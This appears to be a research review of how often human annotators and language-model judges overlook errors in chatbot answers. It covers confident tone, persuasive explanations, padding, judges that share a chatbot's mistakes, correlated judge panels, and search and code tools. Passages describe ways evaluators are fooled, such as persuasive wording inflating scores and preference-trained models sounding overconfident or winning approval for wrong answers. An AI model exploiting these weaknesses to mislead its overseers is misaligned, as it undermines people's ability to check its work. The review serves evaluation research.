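A bug is a reasoning error, but results on code may not carry over to proofs or prose arguments, because a programmer can check a suspected bug by running the program. A reader who doubts a step in an argument has to think it through.

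None of the earlier comparisons shows how often people overlook a wrong mathematical step, or whether language-model judges overlook fewer. Wu and Aji left out mathematics, Li and colleagues' regression on Arena conversations counted mathematical errors together with all other errors, and *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* had no human raters.

People can catch some reasoning errors without special knowledge. One chatbot answer in Cecil and Freedman's guidelines gives times for freezing pork to kill a parasite of 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F and 20 days at 5°F. An annotator objected that these numbers make no sense because they require longer freezing at colder temperatures. But the Mechanical Turk workers often failed to notice that one short text contradicted another, which also takes only careful reading, so crowd annotators may not reliably catch errors like this.

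### Errors that people and judges rank differently

Even when people and language-model judges detect the same errors, they may rank their severity differently. In Sun and colleagues' experiment on picture descriptions, the students considered a wrong gender the most serious error, followed by a wrong clothing colour, a wrong age and a wrong type of clothing. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also put gender first and clothing type last, but they penalized age errors slightly more than colour errors.

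When the students compared a faulty description with a correct one, they scored descriptions with a wrong age about 12 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than descriptions with a wrong colour. GPT-4o's scores for the two differed by only about one point. If one chatbot said that a man in a yellow shirt was wearing purple and another called him a boy, the students would tend to prefer the second description, while GPT-4o would have almost no preference, even though the students and GPT-4o had all noticed both errors.

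Sun and colleagues suggest that people are sensitive to colour because the brain processes it differently from other properties of objects, and that language models lack this sensitivity. They did not test this explanation, and another of their results makes it less convincing. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, ranked the four errors in the same order as the students when it read only text, but the differences in its scores for colour, age and clothing type were small enough to be due to chance.

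How serious people consider each kind of error also varies. In an earlier experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues (2020), crowd annotators considered colour errors the most serious and age errors the least. Sun and colleagues' students judged clothing errors more strictly when they saw the picture instead of a correct description. The average score they gave fell by about 6 points for either the wrong colour or the wrong type of clothing, but hardly changed for the wrong age or gender.

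This evidence comes from 25 students and a few everyday details, so it is of little use for predicting how people rank, for example, a wrong dosage against a missing warning. But it does mean that a judge that catches every error could still choose different winners from people who had also noticed them all.

### Findings by kind of error

The miss rates in this table come from different people, tasks and definitions of error, so a higher rate does not prove that that kind of error is harder to notice. The judges' lead over people may not extend to mistakes about local customs, which native speakers can catch and judges may miss.

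| Kind of error | How often people missed it | Whether judges did better | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False details in long medical answers | About 79% for a single annotator, all kinds of error together (Cecil and Freedman) | Yes. GPT-5 missed about 29%, and its lead seems largest on ordinary medical claims | Good for the overall gap, weaker for the breakdown by kind |
| Missing information and bad references | Unknown, because the guidelines did not ask annotators to look for them | Unclear. Annotators commented on citations more than the judge did | Weak |
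| Contradictions of a source text | At least 60% for Mechanical Turk workers, about 9% for the published labels (Nahum and colleagues) | Much better than the workers, slightly worse than the published labels | Fairly good, but the judges date from 2023 and 2024 |
| Errors in answers to programming questions | 39% for programmers with web access (Kabir and colleagues) | Not tested | Weak, with only 12 participants |
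| Subtle bugs inserted into short programs | More often than either model did (McAleese and colleagues) | Yes, but they also invented more bugs | Good for short Python code |
| Wrong steps in mathematics and argument | Not measured separately by Wu and Aji or by Li and colleagues | Judges did well on planted errors, with no human comparison | Too indirect to support a conclusion |
| Obvious wrong details in picture descriptions | Not a test of detection (Sun and colleagues) | Most models ranked colour errors as less serious than people did | Limited, with 25 students and four types of detail |

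## Does confident wording hide errors?

Annotators miss errors that take knowledge to catch and errors that careful reading would reveal. Several researchers suspect that assertiveness contributes to both. They use the term for how confident and authoritative an answer sounds, whether or not it is right.

### Why tone might matter

Hosking and colleagues propose three explanations. The first is that annotators look for shortcuts, and they notice an answer's tone just by reading it, whereas they have to look up a fact to check it. Annotators may also form a quick opinion of the whole answer that influences every later rating, so an answer they like seems to contain fewer errors. Finally, people may take confident or learned language as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Researchers have mostly studied this effect in speech. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), for example, found that people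 consider non-native speakers less credible.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is the effort of checking, tone should stop mattering once annotators are given the correct answer. If the problem is first impressions, annotators who dislike an answer for one reason should also complain about unrelated errors in it. And if people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, it should affect their judgment of facts more than their judgment of flaws they can see for themselves, such as repetition.

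### Assertive and cautious answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues again had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, but added one of four hidden instructions to most of the requests. These told the model to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use short, simple words, as if for a child, or to use long words and technical terms. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, and the researchers collected 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of crowd annotators gave overall scores, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also labelled 300 answers themselves for each type of error, to estimate how many errors there really were.

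The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of these figures, which give the share of answers marked as containing an error:

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Source inconsistencies, crowd | Source inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
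| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the crowd marked factual errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers. Even if all the crowd's marks were right, the crowd caught only about 9% of the assertive answers with factual errors, compared with 21% for answers written without a hidden instruction.

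The same calculation gives 57% for the cautious answers, but that figure is probably much too high. The crowd marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, so some of the extra marks were probably false alarms. A hesitant tone may make people doubt true statements.

These percentages come from small samples. The researchers' figures are consistent with 6 faulty answers out of 48 for the cautious instruction and 14 out of 57 for the assertive one, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowd's shortfall is more informative because the difference between cautious answers (5.4 percentage points) and assertive ones (22.3) is, by a rough calculation, a little over twice its standard error. Assertiveness therefore probably affects how many errors the crowd misses, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

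Crowd annotators marked factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers. This suggests that long words alone don't make a text seem true.

Repetition provides a clue about the cause because readers can spot it without checking any facts. In the assertive answers, the crowd marked repetition in 1.2% of cases and the researchers in 10.5%. Without a hidden instruction, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. The samples are again small, but if the pattern is real, an assertive tone does more than make factual claims believable. It may also improve people's general impression of an answer or make them read less closely.

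A main weakness of the experiment is that Hosking and colleagues supplied the reference labels themselves, and they acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing, and an answer's style would often have revealed the instruction behind it.

The hidden instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they said it. When instructed to be cautious, one model answered a question about making sloe gin by writing that it didn't know much about the drink, then described ordinary gin instead. When instructed to be assertive, the same model gave a full recipe with quantities. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so annotators had less to check. The number of claims, rather than the tone, may explain part of the crowd's poor record on assertive answers.

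### How much this could change people's choices

The experiment measured the errors that annotators marked, but tone can also influence an annotator who notices nothing wrong. In the formula p = d·a + (1 − d)·s, confident wording could lower the chance of noticing an error (d), the chance of picking the correct answer without noticing one (s), or both.

Suppose an annotator comparing a correct answer with a faulty one notices 21% of errors, picks the correct answer 95% of the time after noticing one, and otherwise guesses. The annotator picks the correct answer 59% of the time. If assertive wording reduces detection to 9%, that figure drops to 54%. If the wording also makes the faulty answer more attractive, so that annotators who miss the error pick the correct answer 30% of the time instead of 50%, it drops to 36%. The 30% is invented, but when people already miss most errors, detection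 can't fall much further, and a preference for confident answers can reduce accuracy more.

People do seem to prefer assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's rated assertiveness and its overall score, compared with 0.53 for complexity. The correlation does not show whether annotators like answers because they sound sure, or whether good answers sound sure because they have something definite to say. The researchers also varied the instructions used to produce the answers. The assertive instruction raised overall scores slightly and the cautious one produced the lowest scores, which is weak evidence that assertiveness itself affects scores. But the instructions also changed the answers' content, which could explain the differences.

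### Answers to a different question

The first experiment included answers to a different request as an attention check, and these also test the idea about first impressions. Annotators correctly marked them as irrelevant and as misrepresenting the request, but marked no more repetition, refusals or formatting errors in them than usual.

But the annotators marked more self-contradictions in addition to the extra factual errors mentioned earlier, and neither kind of error depends on the request. Their instructions were to pass correct but irrelevant information on the factuality check. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators subconsciously decide that an answer is bad and then consider it more likely to contain errors.

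Annotators may have marked some of the extra factual errors because the answers were false of the input they were shown. For example, "it holds two litres" is true of a kettle but false of the lamp whose specifications appear above it. This doesn't explain the extra marks for self-contradiction as well, so a bad first impression probably played a part. The test shows that irrelevance can make an answer seem less accurate, but not that confident wording creates an equally misleading good impression.

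### Copying a chatbot's style

People may rate an answer higher because it is written in the style of a good answer, even when its facts are wrong. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 Mechanical Turk workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

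Training open models to imitate ChatGPT did not improve their accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and more of this training sometimes made them less accurate. The models had learned ChatGPT's writing style without gaining its factual knowledge. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

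Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time may miss such errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the workers did not mark errors and the 255 requests were not the benchmark questions. Some requests may have left little room for factual mistakes. The workers did notice some differences in quality, since they gave higher ratings to imitations built on larger models, which also did better on the benchmarks.

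### Explanations that raise trust

Researchers can separate wording from correctness more cleanly by fixing the answer and varying only the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and ran a similar experiment with trivia questions. In total, 301 people recruited through Prolific read a model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

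People overestimated how often the models' answers were right when they read the default explanations. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations in every combination of three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The overestimation is probably larger in this study than in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Participants estimated the chance that an answer was right, which is a different task from looking for a particular error or choosing between two answers.

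The experiment also shows that confident wording can be useful. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Relying on tone is therefore reasonable if a chatbot sounds sure only when it is likely to be right.

Chatbots' wording often doesn't reflect how certain they are. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) studied a model's explanations of whether political statements were true. They compared how assertive the explanations sounded with the model's internal certainty, an estimate that users normally do not see. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations were too assertive when the model was uncertain.

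Training on people's preferences could make this worse. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

Wen and colleagues (2024) found that people approved a model's wrong answers more often after the model had been trained on human approval than before.

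### Judges and expressions of confidence

Gudibande and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. It often rated the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's. But neither set of ratings shows that the judges missed errors because of how the answers were worded.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a more direct test. Its creators took pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and added phrases that expressed confidence or doubt without changing whether the answer was right. In one example, the correct answer says "I'm not sure, but" the first prime number after 50 is 53, while the incorrect one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Five judges chose the correct answer this often, averaged over both orders:

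| Added phrases | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 89% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Confidence in the wrong answer | 84% | 90% | 82% | 94% | 95% |
| Doubt in the correct answer | 47% | 72% | 58% | 86% | 88% |
| Both | 52% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 90% |

Expressions of confidence did not hide errors from these judges. All five chose the correct answer slightly more often when the wrong one was worded with certainty. Expressions of doubt had a much larger effect and lowered accuracy, especially for the weaker judges. Llama-3-8B chose the correct answer less than half the time when only that answer contained an expression of doubt.

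The added phrases were sometimes clumsy, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and the judges may have penalized the clumsiness. A smoothly authoritative answer might have done better. The test therefore covers explicit claims of certainty but not every confident style.

In another test, nine people judged short factual answers with the reference answers provided. They judged 87.3% correctly both when the answers had no added phrases and when they included expressions of confidence, and 87.0% when they included expressions of doubt. Tone made almost no difference to people who didn't have to look anything up, so this small test supports the explanation based on effort.

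GPT-4o was affected even though it too had reference answers. It accepted 93% of one chatbot's correct answers when they contained no added phrases, but only 74% when they expressed doubt. It may have treated a hesitant answer as a failure to answer. If so, it recognized the correct content but gave more weight to the hesitation.

In another test, Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It chose GPT-4o's answers 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who relied on this judge would penalize a good chatbot for admitting uncertainty. Relying on Arena users would have the same effect, because they also disliked answers that admitted limits.

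### Tone and length with newer judges

Persuasive wording can make a judge too lenient. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that all 14 judges were susceptible to persuasive language in mathematics solutions and often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained it.

An explanation may not need to be deliberately persuasive to sway a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) concerns judges that assess answers about images. With the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the judges' verdicts about as much on average as a deliberately persuasive one. Explanations had a similar effect on the people Steyvers and colleagues tested.

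Explanations can make a judge more likely to accept answers without making it worse at choosing between them. If they make it equally lenient towards right and wrong answers, the effect largely cancels out when both answers come with an explanation. The judge is most likely to choose wrongly when the wrong answer has the more persuasive explanation.

The effect of length depends on the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), researchers added the same harmless padding to answers and measured the resulting bias in each judge. The bias measure was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the more capable MiniMax models. These results come from eight judges and one dataset, so they don't establish that greater capability reduces the bias.

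Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran similar tests on five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the tone and padding tests, both answers were correct but one was clearer, so any change in the verdicts shows how much the judges weigh style, not whether they miss errors.

The judges chose the clearer answer at least 94% of the time when it was left unchanged. When it was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, they chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. The rewriting may also have made the answer less clear, so tone may not account for the whole drop. Also, none of the four tones is simply confident.

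Among newer judges, padding the clearer answer lowered its share of wins by 10 to 19 percentage points, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. The newer judges also penalized invented citations, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded.

One test did involve errors. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better solutions with absurd reasoning but kept the correct final answers. The five judges from 2026 reacted correctly in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the errors were hard to miss. One solution used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to work out the price of a pen.

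A judge that dislikes padding or strange citations could seem good at finding errors when it is not. Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers are usually longer than its correct ones. The judge would tend to choose the correct answers without noticing any false statements, because s in the formula would be above 0.5. If the correct answers were longer, the same dislike would count against them. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each stylistic feature on both the better and the worse answer.

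## How does a judge recognize an error, and when can it not?

To detect a false statement, rather than just penalize the surrounding style, a judge needs something to compare the statement with. It can use facts stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its own attempt at the question, a reference answer in the prompt, or documents it finds by searching.

### Four things to compare an answer with

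An accounting question from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate all four. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end. How does the lease affect her accounts for the year to 31 December 2023 under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard?

The standard allows a simplified treatment for leases of 12 months or less and for low-value assets. The expert spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. Suppose one chatbot answers $7,875 and another answers $10,500 because it doesn't account for the lease starting in April.

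A judge may recall the rule about low-value assets from its training data, which is enough to reject an answer that denies the rule exists. But the experts made Abigail up, so the judge cannot determine her correct expense for 2023 from memory alone. It may also recall the rule incorrectly.

The judge can instead calculate the expense itself and check which chatbot's answer matches. If it gets $7,875, it will choose correctly. If it also fails to account for April, it will get $10,500 and choose the wrong answer.

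With the expert's answer in the prompt, the judge only has to check whether two numbers match, which takes little knowledge of accounting. This fails if the reference is wrong, and it can fail if the error concerns something the reference leaves out. For example, a chatbot might correctly answer $7,875 but wrongly add that the simplified treatment covers any lease of up to two years. A reference containing only the calculation would not expose that mistake.

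A search could expose the error by finding the text of the standard, but the judge would still have to apply the rule to Abigail's lease. The judge might also find a page about ordinary leases, which companies record as an asset and a debt, and wrongly reject the correct answer. A judge that can run code can check the arithmetic, but the code won't show which accounting rule applies.

All four help with detection only. A judge may still give a detected error little weight, as GPT-4 did with the "Ollivander Method".

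### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much judges depend on being able to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions like the one about Abigail, along with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers got three human verdicts on whether it was correct. For the finance questions, the annotators were the same professionals. They had the reference answers and could look things up but not consult a chatbot. They had to mark an answer wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

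Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one test, they saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to choose the more correct one, in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, it counted as a tie. Since the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table gives the agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, for three of the judges:

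| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

If GPT-4o never declared a tie, a kappa of 0.78 would mean it chose the correct answer in about 89% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean about 65%. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. The other two judges, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B, showed the same pattern.

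With an expert's reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had answered wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83. It could tell the two answers apart once it had a correct one to compare them with, which suggests that its low kappa without a reference wasn't simply because those questions are harder to judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.63 with an expert's reference on the questions it had answered wrong, about twice GPT-4o's kappa without one.

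Giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference helped it judge questions it had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, its kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, though this drop could be due to chance. In a separate test, judges marking one answer at a time approved their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The difference was especially large when they had no reference or only their own answer as a reference.

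Krumdick and colleagues also tested how much harm a wrong reference does. They edited the experts' answers to keep the style but reach a different result. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with an edited one. With a reference taken from an unrelated question, it was 0.50, about the same as with no reference. The judges often rejected correct answers because the answers didn't match the edited reference, although a judge sometimes recognized that the reference was wrong and ignored it.

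References written by GPT-4o, which people had checked and found correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for the experts' references. A developer may therefore be able to save effort by having people check a model's answers instead of writing new ones. Skipping the check is risky, because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues had to correct those 15 before the experiment.

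The judges in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones can probably answer more of the questions. But developers also need to evaluate newer chatbots on harder questions, and the judge will be unable to answer some of those too. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages with and without a reference answer, and they warn that judges can be too lenient without one.

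### Nonsensical reasoning

A judge can recognize some bad reasoning without an outside source. *Justice or Prejudice?* describes two answers that correctly conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. One explains that 0.8 is greater than 0.11, while the other claims that 3.8 is greater because it has fewer digits. A judge that checks only the conclusion would accept both, which the study calls fallacy-oversight bias.

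The researchers tested for it with 500 questions from two mathematics datasets and one science dataset. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each question, then rewrote the better one to make its logic "completely chaotic". Six judges compared each pair before and after the rewriting. If a judge changed its choice, the researchers counted the new choice as correct, because they assumed the originally worse answer was now better. On this measure, ChatGPT was right in 91.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 98.4% and Claude 3.5 in 98.5%.

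The paper interprets these scores inconsistently. It generally defines robustness as the share of verdicts that stay the same, which here would mean that the judges almost always overlooked the chaotic logic. But its description of this test counts changed verdicts as correct. The second reading is more plausible because under it the more capable judges score better, and because it fits Lukassen and colleagues' finding that judges from 2026 usually reject absurd reasoning.

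Completely chaotic logic is much easier to notice than one wrong step in an otherwise sound argument, so the high scores don't mean that judges rarely overlook faulty reasoning. Judges may also be better at reacting to faulty reasoning than at saying what is wrong with it. In a separate test, the researchers asked two judges to identify the bias in a comparison. When the bias was fallacy oversight, GPT-4-Turbo named it correctly 52% of the time and Claude 3.5 46%, although both almost always reported some bias.

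### Mistakes that the judge shares with the chatbot

A judge that answers questions well can still be bad at finding a particular chatbot's errors, because it may share them. Models trained on similar text can learn the same misconceptions, and a model trained on another model's answers can copy that model's mistakes.

Suppose a chatbot and a judge each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the judge misses an error only when it would make the same mistake itself. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge also fails 20% of the questions the chatbot gets wrong, so it catches at least 80% of the errors. But if the judge makes the same mistake as the chatbot on 60% of those questions, it catches only 40%. The judge answers 80% of questions correctly in both cases, so testing its answers would not reveal the problem.

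Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' answers to multiple-choice questions are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of about 65.3% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

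This measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In Abigail's case, a judge that calculates $10,500 would reject a chatbot's answer of $3,000, though for the wrong reason. It would miss the error only if the chatbot had also answered $10,500.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer.

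All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. This is partly because accurate models deserve higher scores and tend to be similar to accurate judges. But the relationship remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the free-text answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% compared with 41%. If the free-text questions were about as hard as the multiple-choice ones, the judge overrated both models, and it overrated the one from its own family more.

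These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show which errors the judges missed. Models that make similar mistakes may also write similarly, and a judge could favor them for their style. Still, the result means that a developer can't avoid the problem just by choosing a judge other than the chatbot under test. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable, which would make it harder to find a judge that doesn't make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

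### Why agreement among judges can mislead

Developers sometimes ask several judges and trust the verdict more when they all agree. This works well if the judges make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to be wrong on the same questions, extra judges add less information, and a standard formula estimates how much less:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge.

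In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

Of about 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 15% of the time (51 out of 341) if they chose the same wrong label on each of the 51 items, which they may not have done. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items were false reports of a contradiction, so judges can agree on an error that isn't there.

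*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges with publicly available weights. Even when all ten agreed, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, but the full panel was still equivalent to only about 3.4 independent judges.

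Panels are still useful despite these results, since two or three independent opinions are better than one. But a panel's agreement is a poor substitute for reference labels that people have checked. If Seo and colleagues had not examined the disputed labels themselves, for instance, they would have accepted any mistake their three judges shared.

### Judges with search and code

Web search and code execution give a judge information that doesn't come from its own weights, so they might expose mistakes that it shares with the chatbot. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that uses both. A language model selects the tools that suit the answers. One tool, adapted from a fact-checker by Wei and colleagues (2024), splits an answer into factual claims and searches the web for evidence on each. Another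 runs code, and a third uses code to check mathematics. The model then uses the results to choose an answer. If no tool seems useful, a judge without tools chooses instead.

For long factual answers, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each question and planted factual errors in one of them. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. A more elaborate prompt, which among other things told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, provided most of that gain without any tools, raising accuracy to 78%. Adding the tools to that judge raised its accuracy only to 80%.

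Non-expert human annotators compared the same answers. They declared a tie in 18% of cases, and when they chose an answer, they were right 77% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, their accuracy was about 72%, higher than GPT-4o's with the simple prompt but lower than GPT-4o's with the elaborate one.

The tools helped most with difficult programming problems. Findeis and colleagues took 310 problems and paired a correct existing solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time. Judges that merely missed the bugs would have chosen it about half the time, so something else about GPT-4's solutions must have biased them. The researchers suggest that the judges preferred code that resembled their own. With the tools, the judge that used the elaborate prompt improved from 38% to 72%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from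 31% to 71%.

The results for difficult mathematics were mixed. The researchers used 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve and paired its wrong answers with the correct ones. The judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the elaborate prompt without tools did better. Krumdick and colleagues found judges least reliable under these conditions, with wrong answers that are the model's own, on problems it has failed. On another set of mathematics problems, the tools improved on the elaborate prompt.

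On simple programming tasks, GPT-4-class judges were right more than 97% of the time without the tools. The tools lowered their accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, perhaps because running the code introduced new mistakes. The tools improved results on short factual questions and simple mathematics. On general chat and safety questions, which they were not designed for, they lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

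Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the cases that the judge with tools got wrong. In 9, it had chosen an unsuitable tool, such as a fact-check when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, it was wrong both with and without tools. With the search tool, the language model decides whether a web page supports a claim, and nothing checks that the page is right, so the judge can still accept a false statement after looking it up.

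## Do judges still find errors outside benchmark-style questions?

A judge that can search the web or run code does best when somebody has already written down the right answer. A question is benchmark-like if it has a short answer and a known solution, is about a widely documented subject, and is in English, as with "What is the capital of Australia?"

Judging is easier when an answer is short, because it contains few statements to check, and when the problem has a known solution or a familiar subject, because the judge has something to compare the answer with. It is also easier in English, because developers train most models on far more English than, say, Bengali.

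Many ordinary requests to chatbots fail at least one of these conditions. Judges can still do well. GPT-5 found far more errors than the annotators did in Cecil and Freedman's medical answers, which were long and specialized. But medicine is heavily documented, and those answers were in English. Judges did worse in tests on local customs, Korean general knowledge and hotel advertising.

### Local customs

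*JuICE* covers everyday requests such as writing a story, suggesting ideas or giving advice. Three chatbots wrote 1,050 responses set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh, some in English and some in the country's main language. Two native speakers and two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each response. The native speakers had lived in the country for at least half their lives, and most were under 25. They then reviewed each other's marks and the judges', and the confirmed marks became a reference list of 7,470 errors.

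The researchers scored ten other models against this list. These are the results for six of them:

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 59% |

Even the best of these judges missed more than 40% of the confirmed errors, and about half of the flags from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not match any confirmed error.

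The precision figures are probably too low, though. Native speakers who reviewed the marks of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 agreed with 84% to 93% of them on average, depending on the judge, country and language. Even if the two reviewers never objected to the same mark, both would have accepted at least 68%. The newer models from the same companies are unlikely to be right less than half the time. Many of their unmatched flags are probably real errors that nobody had checked, like the new flags in Cecil and Freedman's repeat runs. Other flags may not have matched because the judge highlighted different words from the annotators.

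The native speakers also missed many errors. They marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, while the reference list has 7.1, so a single annotator found at most 32% of the listed errors. The share is probably closer to 24%, because the other annotator rejected some of the marks. The best judges' recall is well above this, but the list favors models that resemble Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, since it includes errors that only those two found. Claude Opus 4.7, which is from a different company, had a recall of 36%, only slightly above the 32% maximum for a single annotator.

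Judges do worse on the errors that people noticed. Of the confirmed errors that native speakers had themselves marked, Gemini 3 Flash found 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%, and no other judge found more. A judge may therefore report more errors than a native speaker does and still miss over half of those that native speakers report.

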